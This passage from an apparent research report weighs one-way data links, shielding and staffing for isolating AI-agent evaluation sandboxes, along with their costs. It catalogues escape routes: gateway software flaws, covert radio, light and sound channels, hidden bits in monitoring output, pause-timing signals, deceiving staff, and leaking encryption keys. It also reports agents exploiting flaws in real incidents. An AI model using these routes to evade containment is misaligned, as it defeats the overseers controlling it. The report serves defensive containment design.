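|---|---|---|
| Auto-review of a tool call | Review happens before the call runs | None, if the reviewer blocks the call |
| Response to an intruder alarm under the draft SL5 Standard | 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store sensitive material | 30 or 90 |
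| AISI's staff on 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | Up to 360 |
| OpenAI's new rule for its reasoning monitors | About an hour, if notification and assessment take 30 minutes each | 360 |
| OpenAI's staff on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes from the alert until they began stopping runs | About 2,000 |

The alarm times are for break-ins at a secure room, but they suggest how quickly staff kept nearby could reach a machine. OpenAI plans an automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page "within a short period of time", but gives no figure for that period.

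All these delays except the first begin with an alert, and the time before the alert can be much longer. In AISI's exercise, the unsanctioned activity began three days before the alert. A researcher watching live might shorten that time but would still depend on the staff inside for the rest.

An operator could instead let the researcher send a stop order over a dedicated inward link. A command that permanently ends the run gives the agent almost nothing to exploit, because the agent is no longer running to use the information. Pausing is riskier, because an outsider who can repeatedly pause and resume a run can use the lengths of the pauses to send a message to any agent that can read a clock.

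## Recorded ways around one-way links

There seems to be no public case of an attacker sending data backwards through a correctly built optical diode. In the recorded breaches of isolated networks, data crossed by another route, such as a thumb drive. Researchers have also found flaws in the software sold with one-way links, and in laboratories they have sent data between unconnected computers by radio, light and sound.

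### The link itself

In *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, Gleeson and Donovan call an optical diode "provably secure" for its purpose of blocking one direction of a single link. They worked at Australia's nuclear science agency, where a diode carries data from a research reactor's control system to the network for its scientific instruments.

That conclusion applies to fibre with separate sending and receiving circuits, which anyone can confirm by opening the transceiver. Copper cable is less certain because an ordinary network card may be able to swap its sending and receiving wires, and nobody can tell by looking. Even with fibre, the extra transceiver that shines a steady signal at the sender has to be on the sending side, because it could become a return path if the receiving side controlled it.

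Gleeson and Donovan then defeated the protection without touching the fibre. They built a device that could be hidden inside a computer on the protected side and accept commands from outside. An attacker could combine it with the diode's outgoing data to hold a two-way session. The demonstration assumed that someone had tampered with the computer before delivery and that the facility trusted it on arrival. The same device would also defeat a complete air gap.

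Archer News' *Trying to break the "unbreakable"* describes how Monta Elkins, an industrial security researcher, used radio to get around a home-made data diode. He put malware on the diode's computers, then used the radio connection to switch off the cooling fan in a model nuclear plant. Two vendors, Owl and Waterfall, told Archer News that their products were more complex and not vulnerable. A third, Advenica, said it had designed its product with such attacks in mind. Elkins had not tested any of these products, and he still recommends diodes.

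An agent in a sandbox might gain control of the sending computer by itself. It would probably also need control of the receiving computer to copy Elkins's attack.

### Flaws in gateway software

Published flaws in three gateway products show how an agent might gain that control:

| Product | Disclosed | Side affected | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbit Data Diode | May 2022 | Sending | Gain full administrative control of the server |
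| Fox DataDiode | January 2023 | Receiving | Crash the receiving side or run code on it |
| DataFlowX DataDiodeX | September 2024 | Not stated | Reach files outside the permitted folder |

The Fox flaws are the most worrying for an outward monitoring link. A NATO researcher reported them in July 2022, and the maker fixed them about six weeks later, according to NCC Group's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023). The more serious one mattered only if the customer had enabled file transfers. But it could have let a remote attacker run code on the receiving computer, according to NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 in its own entry, *CVE-2022-47526* (2023).

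NCC Group says the flaws could not have leaked data in any scenario. That may reassure a customer who uses the diode to keep secrets on the receiving side, since stolen data still could not travel back. The flaws would still matter to an evaluator with an agent on the sending side, because the agent would in effect have escaped if its code ran on the receiving computer. The agent would receive no confirmation over the link, and having to attack without seeing error messages would make success less likely.

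The Arbit flaw affected only some configurations, and Arbit (2022) notes that the hardware still enforced the direction. But an agent that took over the sending server could replace the monitoring stream with false records or remove any limits set in software. The third flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024), has a severity rating of 7.5.

None of these notices mentions an actual attack. Three disclosures are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, and a vendor with no published flaws may have had less outside scrutiny.

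### Removable media

In autumn 2008, a worm called agent.btz spread through the US military's classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes members of the clean-up effort who were less sure who was responsible and could not establish whether any data had got out. The secret networks had very few connections to the internet, so the worm's operators may have had no way to control it there.

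The worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk, yet removing it took nearly 14 months. After more than a month, the general in charge of defending the networks still could not find out how many computers they contained. The military banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

According to CHDS, a US homeland security education centre, Lynn said someone had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. An inward one-way link could have moved that data. It could also have carried an infected file, but staff would have had one route to check instead of every drive on the base.

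Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was much more advanced. It used at least four previously unknown flaws and could spread through shared network folders and printers as well as USB drives. Sella Nevo, who directed a research centre at RAND, discussed it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All were built for some form of espionage, and all used USB drives to carry data in and out. ESET could study only malware that had been found, and finding it can take a long time. One sample dated from 2005, but researchers did not publicly describe that malware until 2014 (SecurityWeek).

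TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that a group called GoldenJackal also used USB drives to steal data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, and cleaning every drive before it enters the isolated network. A one-way link gives staff less reason to use drives, but a slow link can have the opposite effect. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 Standard requires encrypted physical media for any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds its bandwidth cap. Encryption protects the data if someone loses the drive, but it does not make an infected file safe to open. An evaluator might likewise carry packet captures out on a drive if they were too large for the monitoring link.

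### Insiders

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from the military's secret network. Manning had a security clearance and authorised access, according to StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2010). The military had already restricted thumb drives, but Manning used a CD. Military Periscope's *Cyber Command Goes After Disks, Other Removable Media* (2010) reported that US Cyber Command ordered troops that December to stop using all removable media on the secret network.

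Three years later, Edward Snowden, a contractor, took classified files out of a National Security Agency site in Hawaii. US officials said he used a thumb drive, which the agency supposedly barred, according to emptywheel's *DOD, in 2015, After Next Big Leak* (2013).

A one-way link into a classified network could not have stopped either leak, because neither Manning nor Snowden sent the files back over it. Limiting the number of people with access helps more. Nevo gives the example of a company with 50 employees who can each copy a model's weights. If the company is 98% confident in each one, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

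0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

The 98% is an illustration, not a measured rate. The same calculation for ten people gives an 18% chance of at least one leak. If the stream contained secrets, the count would also have to include people observing the evaluation remotely.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, with repeat checks every 13 to 18 months. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to guard against the most capable states, and suggest that governments may have to help.

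### Tampered equipment

An attacker can also compromise equipment that a protected site trusts. The spying group Tick targeted a secure USB drive made by a South Korean defence company, according to *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The manufacturer had designed the drive to follow South Korea's security guidelines, so a site that allowed only such drives would still have been exposed. Unit 42 considers the technique uncommon.

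Software updates can reach many more targets. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, about 18,000 organisations installed an update containing a backdoor. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers then chose more than 200 of them to infiltrate further and went undetected for about 14 months. Their malware waited about two weeks before contacting outside servers for instructions, and a person directed each intrusion.

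An inward one-way link would have let such an update through but blocked the malware from contacting its operators. That protection may be weaker in a sandbox, because an agent that discovered the backdoor could decide how to use it without an outside operator.

### What an agent could do without help

Most of these historical attacks relied on a person to carry, install or copy something. That person did not always know it. An agent would be limited in a similar way:

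| Route | What an agent could do alone | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in gateway software | Attack the sending server, or send harmful data to the receiving one | A usable flaw |
| Removable media | Write to a drive that is already connected | Someone to move the drive |
| Insider | Try to persuade or deceive staff | Someone who acts on the message |
| Tampered equipment | Use a hidden device or function that it finds | Someone to have supplied the equipment |

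Software flaws are the clearest danger because agents found and used them in July. An agent could also use a forgotten network connection without human help, but a message hidden in permitted output works only if a reader understands it.

In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) considers getting data out of an air-gapped network harder than getting malware in. For an agent that already has an outgoing monitoring link, getting a reply is harder. The reply could arrive on a drive that staff use to carry data both in and out, or come from an employee who reads the agent's messages and answers them.

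### Radio, light and sound

Physical covert channels carry data without a cable or drive meant for that purpose. Some need only software on the sending computer, while others need extra hardware hidden nearby. The table gives results collected by Guri and by MIRI.

| Medium | Hidden hardware on the sending side? | Published rate, bits a second | Distance or barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | No | 300,000 | Almost touching |
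| Radio | No | 100,000 | 15 cm concrete wall |
| Power lines | No | 1,000 | Not given |
| Light | No | Hundreds, with a suitable sensor | Tens to hundreds of metres for some cameras |
| Magnetic field | No | 40 | 1.5 m, through a metal cage |
| Magnetic field | No | 5 | 12.5 cm, through a shielded bag |
| Sound in air | Yes | 800,000 | 0.7 m |
| Sound in air | Yes | 180,000 | 6 m |
| Sound in metal | Yes | 17.4 million | 6.35 cm of steel |
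| Sound in metal | Yes | 2 million | 5 cm of aluminium |

The rate and the distances for light come from different experiments, so a distant camera may not be able to receive hundreds of bits a second. Guri also reports software-only channels that use sound over a few metres, heat between neighbouring computers, and vibrations in a table, but gives no rates for them.

"Software-only" describes only the sending side. A device within range, such as a phone, a camera or another computer running malware, still has to pick up the signal, so an agent would need an accomplice or a second compromised device. The German research university KIT (2021) observed that earlier attacks worked only over short distances or at low rates, and that many could only take data out.

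These are laboratory results. The field cases in Guri's review involved USB drives, compromised suppliers and insiders. Guri's own laboratory developed many of the physical channels, so the review is a good guide to what researchers have achieved but offers little evidence that attackers use these channels. None of the 17 sets of malware in ESET's study depended on such a channel to move data in or out.

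However, spies have long listened to signals that equipment gives off by accident. Nevo says several countries knew about this around the time of the Second World War, about four decades before the first unclassified research appeared in 1985. This differs from malware deliberately sending a signal, but it shows that governments can keep a working method secret for decades. The lack of public cases is therefore only modest evidence that nobody uses these channels.

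### Shielding, filtering and inspection

Defenders can slow a physical channel by weakening its signal or adding noise. The theoretical maximum rate is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the range of frequencies available in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. With 10,000 hertz and a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, the maximum is about 67,000 bits a second. If shielding makes the signal 10,000 times weaker, the maximum falls to about 144.

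Thiergart and colleagues require several such measures in rooms that hold the protected network:

- Shielding in the walls keeps radio signals inside, and separate power conditioning keeps outsiders from learning anything through the power lines.
- Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and the rooms normally have no windows.
- Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.
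- Inspectors examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods that include X-rays and electrical tests.

The draft also raises the possibility of an advanced AI model deliberately using its computer's emissions to communicate, but gives no example. The rule for racks covers only the weight enclaves, so a sandbox outside them would have the room's shielding but not necessarily its own. A signal could then pass between two machines in the same room, including the two sides of a one-way link if both were there. Governments address this with red-black separation, which keeps sensitive equipment physically apart from less secure equipment.

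Filters and shields also have gaps. MIRI notes that commercial power filters built to government standards typically let some low frequencies through. It calculates that each power cable could leak a theoretical maximum of 10,000 to 67,000 bits a second, and that the 64 cables serving a group of eight racks could together leak up to 4.3 million. That combined rate would be more than enough to carry the text of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example. MIRI suggests adding electrical noise that an attacker cannot predict and monitoring for signals that should not be there. It based its proposals on three weeks of research and expects anyone adopting them would first want to build and attack a prototype.

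Monitoring for unusual signals can produce many false alarms because ordinary computers and screens emit signals too. Guri warns that malware with high privileges can bypass software that looks for suspicious behaviour on the sending computer. Agents obtained such privileges in July, so an evaluator would be safer putting the detection equipment where agents could not control it.

Inspection works best against widespread tampering. If a fraction *p* of devices contains hidden hardware, and inspectors always recognise it, the chance that a random sample of *n* devices includes at least one is

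1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Checking 60 devices gives a 95% chance of finding an affected one if 5% of devices are affected, but only about a 6% chance if just one device among 1,000 is. One hidden transmitter may be enough to get around a one-way link, so inspectors would do better to examine every device near the link than to sample the whole building evenly.

### Too slow for weights, fast enough for a key

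MIRI would tolerate a few thousand bits a second of hidden traffic, while Nevo worries about physical signals that reveal passwords and encryption keys. The two positions are compatible because MIRI is mainly concerned with large transfers. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model's weights would take years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. Even the slowest magnetic channel in the table could send the key in 51 seconds.

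The fastest software-only channels may also be fast enough to steal model weights. At 100,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte file would take two and a half years to send, but 16-fold compression would reduce that to about two months. The thief would need to keep a receiver just beyond the wall throughout, and the signal would have to stay reliable.

A short secret can also give access to a large one. Under the draft SL5 Standard, staff may carry encrypted weights between sites on physical media. Someone who stole a drive would still need the key, which is short enough that even a very slow channel could leak it.

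For most agent evaluations, shielding against slow outgoing signals would add little, because an agent could already hide several bits a second in the wording of its monitoring stream. An evaluator may have more reason to shield a sandbox against incoming signals, which could bring an agent the replies that a one-way link keeps out. Guri describes a laboratory channel that uses infrared light to carry data both ways, and Elkins's radio connection also carried data both ways.

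## What one-way monitoring costs

The parts for a one-way link can cost as little as $70, but approval, secure rooms and staff can cost millions. Isolation also slows research and can make an agent look less capable than it is.

### Equipment

Story and den Besten bought the parts for their link on Amazon in spring 2025. Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, over 1,400 times the price of those parts.

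The two prices cover different things. The $70 price excludes the computers at each end, and the buyer has to set up, test and maintain the software. A commercial product usually includes software that converts common types of data for the link, and the manufacturer can supply updates and repairs. Some products also have a security certificate, which some buyers' rules require. Features vary between products, so prices are hard to compare.

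Free software can bring legal costs. Story and den Besten warn that Lidi, the fastest reliable program in their tests, may infringe Qualcomm's patents on the error correction method Lidi uses. Pydiode and UDPcast use techniques in the public domain.

At $100 an hour, $100,000 pays for 1,000 hours of an engineer's time, or about six months. An evaluator that could build and maintain its own link in fewer hours would save money, if nobody required a certified product.

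### Approving and running a guard

The US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs guards that other agencies can pay to use. The newest public prices found are in DISA's *Defense Working Capital Fund Billing Prices for Fiscal Year 2018* (2017). A new filter cost $183,986 to develop, certify and deploy, then $6,149 a month to keep running. The monthly fee covered security assessments, renewed accreditation, configuration management, a help desk and replacement of old equipment. Over five years, one filter would cost

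$183,986 + 60 × $6,149 ≈ $553,000.

Upkeep makes up two-thirds of that cost. An evaluator that exported event records, system logs, screenshots and packet captures might need a filter for each, which would cost about $2.2 million over five years at the same rates. DISA also warned that complex requirements might cost more, and an agent's free text would probably count as complex.

These prices are old and apply only to government customers, who share DISA's equipment. According to Adam, US officials are pushing agencies to replace their local guards with shared services to reduce the long-term costs of security and upkeep. A private evaluator with no shared service to join would probably pay more.

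Someone also has to watch for attacks on the network around the guard. DISA charged $48,120 a year for its basic network defence service, plus at least $33,588 a year for each intrusion-detection sensor.

Certification can also delay improvements. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) describes Radiant Mercury, a guard that serves more than 420 sites. Every new version goes through factory tests, tests by a separate team, and certification at government laboratories. The Navy planned to deliver version 6.0 one quarter after its certification test and version 7.0 a year after its own test. An earlier version's test had been delayed by two quarters. An evaluator that changed its log format every month could not wait that long for each change.

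The US Navy budgeted $2.1 million for Radiant Mercury's development in 2014 and about $1 million for each of the next two years. Customers also paid a surcharge on new orders and an annual fee for every system in use.

### Compliance at nuclear plants

The best public figures on the cost of cybersecurity at nuclear plants are forecasts. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis of Final Power Reactor Security Requirements* estimated what each site would spend to comply with the 2009 cybersecurity rule:

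| Item | One-time cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the security plan | $19,200 | None listed |
| Staff time to assess systems and set up the programme | $600,000 | None listed |
| Equipment | $375,000, including installation | $75,000 for maintenance |
| One hour of training for 2,000 people | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,194,200 | $275,000 |

The NRC expected the industry to spend about $78 million on initial cybersecurity costs across 65 sites, roughly two-thirds of the $116 million it expected for the initial costs of all the new security requirements. Equipment accounts for less than a third of the initial cybersecurity cost. The NRC did not price one-way gateways separately, and its estimate covers a cybersecurity programme for the whole plant.

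The industry later argued that the NRC's cost estimates for a similar proposed rule, covering sites that handle nuclear fuel, were far too low. The NRC's draft estimate was $273,000 per site. Ashkeboussi (2016), writing for the trade body NEI in *Fuel Cycle Facility Cyber Security Implementation Costs*, gave an average of $1.8 million, with a range from $892,000 to $2.8 million.

NEI had an interest in making the rule look expensive, but the letter gives specific reasons for the difference. For example, the most heavily regulated sites might each have to examine up to 13,000 digital devices to find as many as 800 that needed protection. Ashkeboussi also says the industry's concern came partly from experience with the reactor rule. If the NRC had underestimated that rule's initial cost by the same factor, it would have been nearly $8 million a site, though the letter does not report what reactors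 spent.

An agent sandbox has far fewer devices than a nuclear plant, so an evaluator should need much less time to list and check them. Staff time could still cost more than the equipment.

### Secure rooms and vetted staff

In the draft SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling around the secure area. The barrier would also block sound and have no gaps where pipes and cables pass through. Everyone would enter and leave through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops one person from following another in. Cables that carry traffic from the weight enclaves out of the secure area would need hardened, alarmed conduits.

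Developers would have to start paying for this early. Thiergart and colleagues say such facilities take years to plan and can't be added at short notice. They want developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, so a developer might build secure rooms it never needs.

Two authorised people must be present in these rooms. To have them there day and night, all year, a developer would need

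2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4

full-time staff, before allowing for holidays or illness. At $100 an hour, the rate the NRC used for plant staff, their time would cost about $1.75 million a year. Staffing the rooms for only 60 days of testing a year would cost $288,000.

Vetting adds to the cost and may discourage applicants. Under the draft, staff complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those in the two most sensitive tiers also have interviews. People in the higher tiers must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Some restrictions on people in the most sensitive roles continue after they leave.

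Visitors without the highest clearance also need a constant escort who has it, and the facility logs everything they do. Independent researchers who came to read an agent's full record would therefore take up the time of the developer's scarcest staff, and the company they were checking would watch them work.

### Shielding against covert channels

MIRI estimates that materials to suppress physical covert channels would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for a group of eight server racks. At an assumed $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's value. The materials are metal enclosures, power filters, and equipment that jams and detects signals.

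MIRI calls the estimate a work in progress. It assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide, but manufacturers now make most of the suitable power filters to order, largely by hand. The design also allows a leak of a few thousand bits a second. Its enclosures are cheaper than ones that would meet the strict shielding specification in the draft SL5 Standard, so the estimate does not show what meeting that standard would cost.

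Guards and inspections are extra and could cost far more than the materials. MIRI says taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. At $4 million a rack, the loss could reach $40 million, more than 250 times the highest estimate for materials. Some training clusters would also need hundreds of extra optical transceivers per group of racks, which could add several per cent to server costs.

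The estimate also assumes an opponent that fears getting caught, such as a government secretly breaking an AI agreement. An agent might not care about detection if it could finish its task first. An evaluator might then need defences that block a signal rather than only reveal it, and MIRI did not price blocking defences separately.

### Slower research

Because the draft SL5 Standard allows only tested and signed code in the weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. An agent's sandbox is outside the enclaves, so a developer could change it more easily than the software running the model.

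A remote engineer on a one-way link could see an error message but could not run a command to investigate it. If fixing a broken task took five attempts of ten minutes each, the engineer would finish in under an hour with a normal connection. If staff on site brought in changes once a day, the same work would take five days. A team of three with nothing else to do, at $100 an hour each, would lose $12,000 of working time.

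Missing packages can cause similar delays because one package often depends on others. An agent may report that it needs a package, and staff may learn only after installing it that it needs another. Staff can avoid some of these delays by loading a large collection of packages beforehand, but then they have more to screen.

These delays are illustrative, but an evaluator could measure its own by recording how long each change waits for approval and how long the work takes.

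### Results that understate an agent's ability

An agent that lacks its normal tools may fail a task it could otherwise complete. If it would succeed on a fraction *s* of tasks with normal tools, and missing tools make a fraction *m* of the tasks impossible, its measured score is

*s*(1 − *m*),

provided that the affected tasks are no easier or harder for it than the rest. An agent that should score 60% would score 54% if missing tools ruined one task in ten. If the developer had decided to add safeguards at 55%, the missing tools would have changed the decision.

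The loss may be smaller in practice because a capable agent can sometimes write its own replacement for a missing program. But writing one uses time or text that the evaluator may have limited.

Researchers can find some of these failures by reading transcripts, as AISI did when it found tool faults. They can then install the missing tool and repeat the task. It is harder to notice online help that an agent would have used but never requested because it had no internet access. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a public attack they had retrieved online. A fully isolated test would not have measured that ability, even though a criminal's agent would probably have internet access.

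Isolation can also make a result more accurate. An agent with internet access may find a published solution, so its score would partly reflect how well it searches. Evaluators may therefore prefer an isolated test for measuring what a model can do unaided. To estimate how much damage the model could do in the world, they need to give it realistic tools or treat the isolated score as a likely minimum.

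An evaluator could estimate the effect of isolation by giving agents the same harmless tasks with and without their usual tools. The difference in performance would be only a rough guide to the effect on dangerous tasks, which may need more specialised software.

### Rented machines or a purpose-built facility

An evaluator using rented cloud machines pays for them as needed and can change a sandbox quickly. But it usually can't install its own fibre in the provider's building, so its isolation depends on software settings. Adam reports that cloud companies under US government contract already run shared guards, which gives government customers another option.

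An evaluator with its own machines in its own room can install a one-way link and inspect the cables. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. For a closed model, the evaluator would have to persuade the developer to supply the weights.

A purpose-built centre like the one RAND describes gives stronger protection, but its fixed software and limited connections suit few kinds of research.

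| | Rented cloud machines | Evaluator's own room | Purpose-built facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces isolation | Software settings | A one-way link and checks for other connections | One-way links, a secure building and vetted staff |
| Adding a missing package | Usually immediate | Staff have to bring it in | Staff have to screen it first |
| Largest cost | Machine time | Probably engineers' time | Buildings, hardware and staff |
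| Who could probably afford it | Most evaluators, including universities | Specialist evaluators and government institutes | Leading developers and governments |

A well-funded evaluator can afford even a commercial diode. The outside investigation of OpenAI's July incident used about $400,000 in API credits in six days, which is about what four diodes would cost at $100,000 each. A university group that already had suitable computers could build a link for much less, but would still need someone to maintain it.

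Few independent evaluators could afford a purpose-built facility. Eight racks at MIRI's assumed price would cost $32 million, not counting the building. A leading developer may already own the racks, so its main additional burdens would be construction, security and lost research time. Independent evaluators could work as guests in a developer's facility, or use a government facility if one were available.

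An evaluator could also keep most of its work on rented machines and use an isolated room only for its most dangerous tests. It would then pay for two people on site during those tests instead of all year, and its other research could continue at normal speed.
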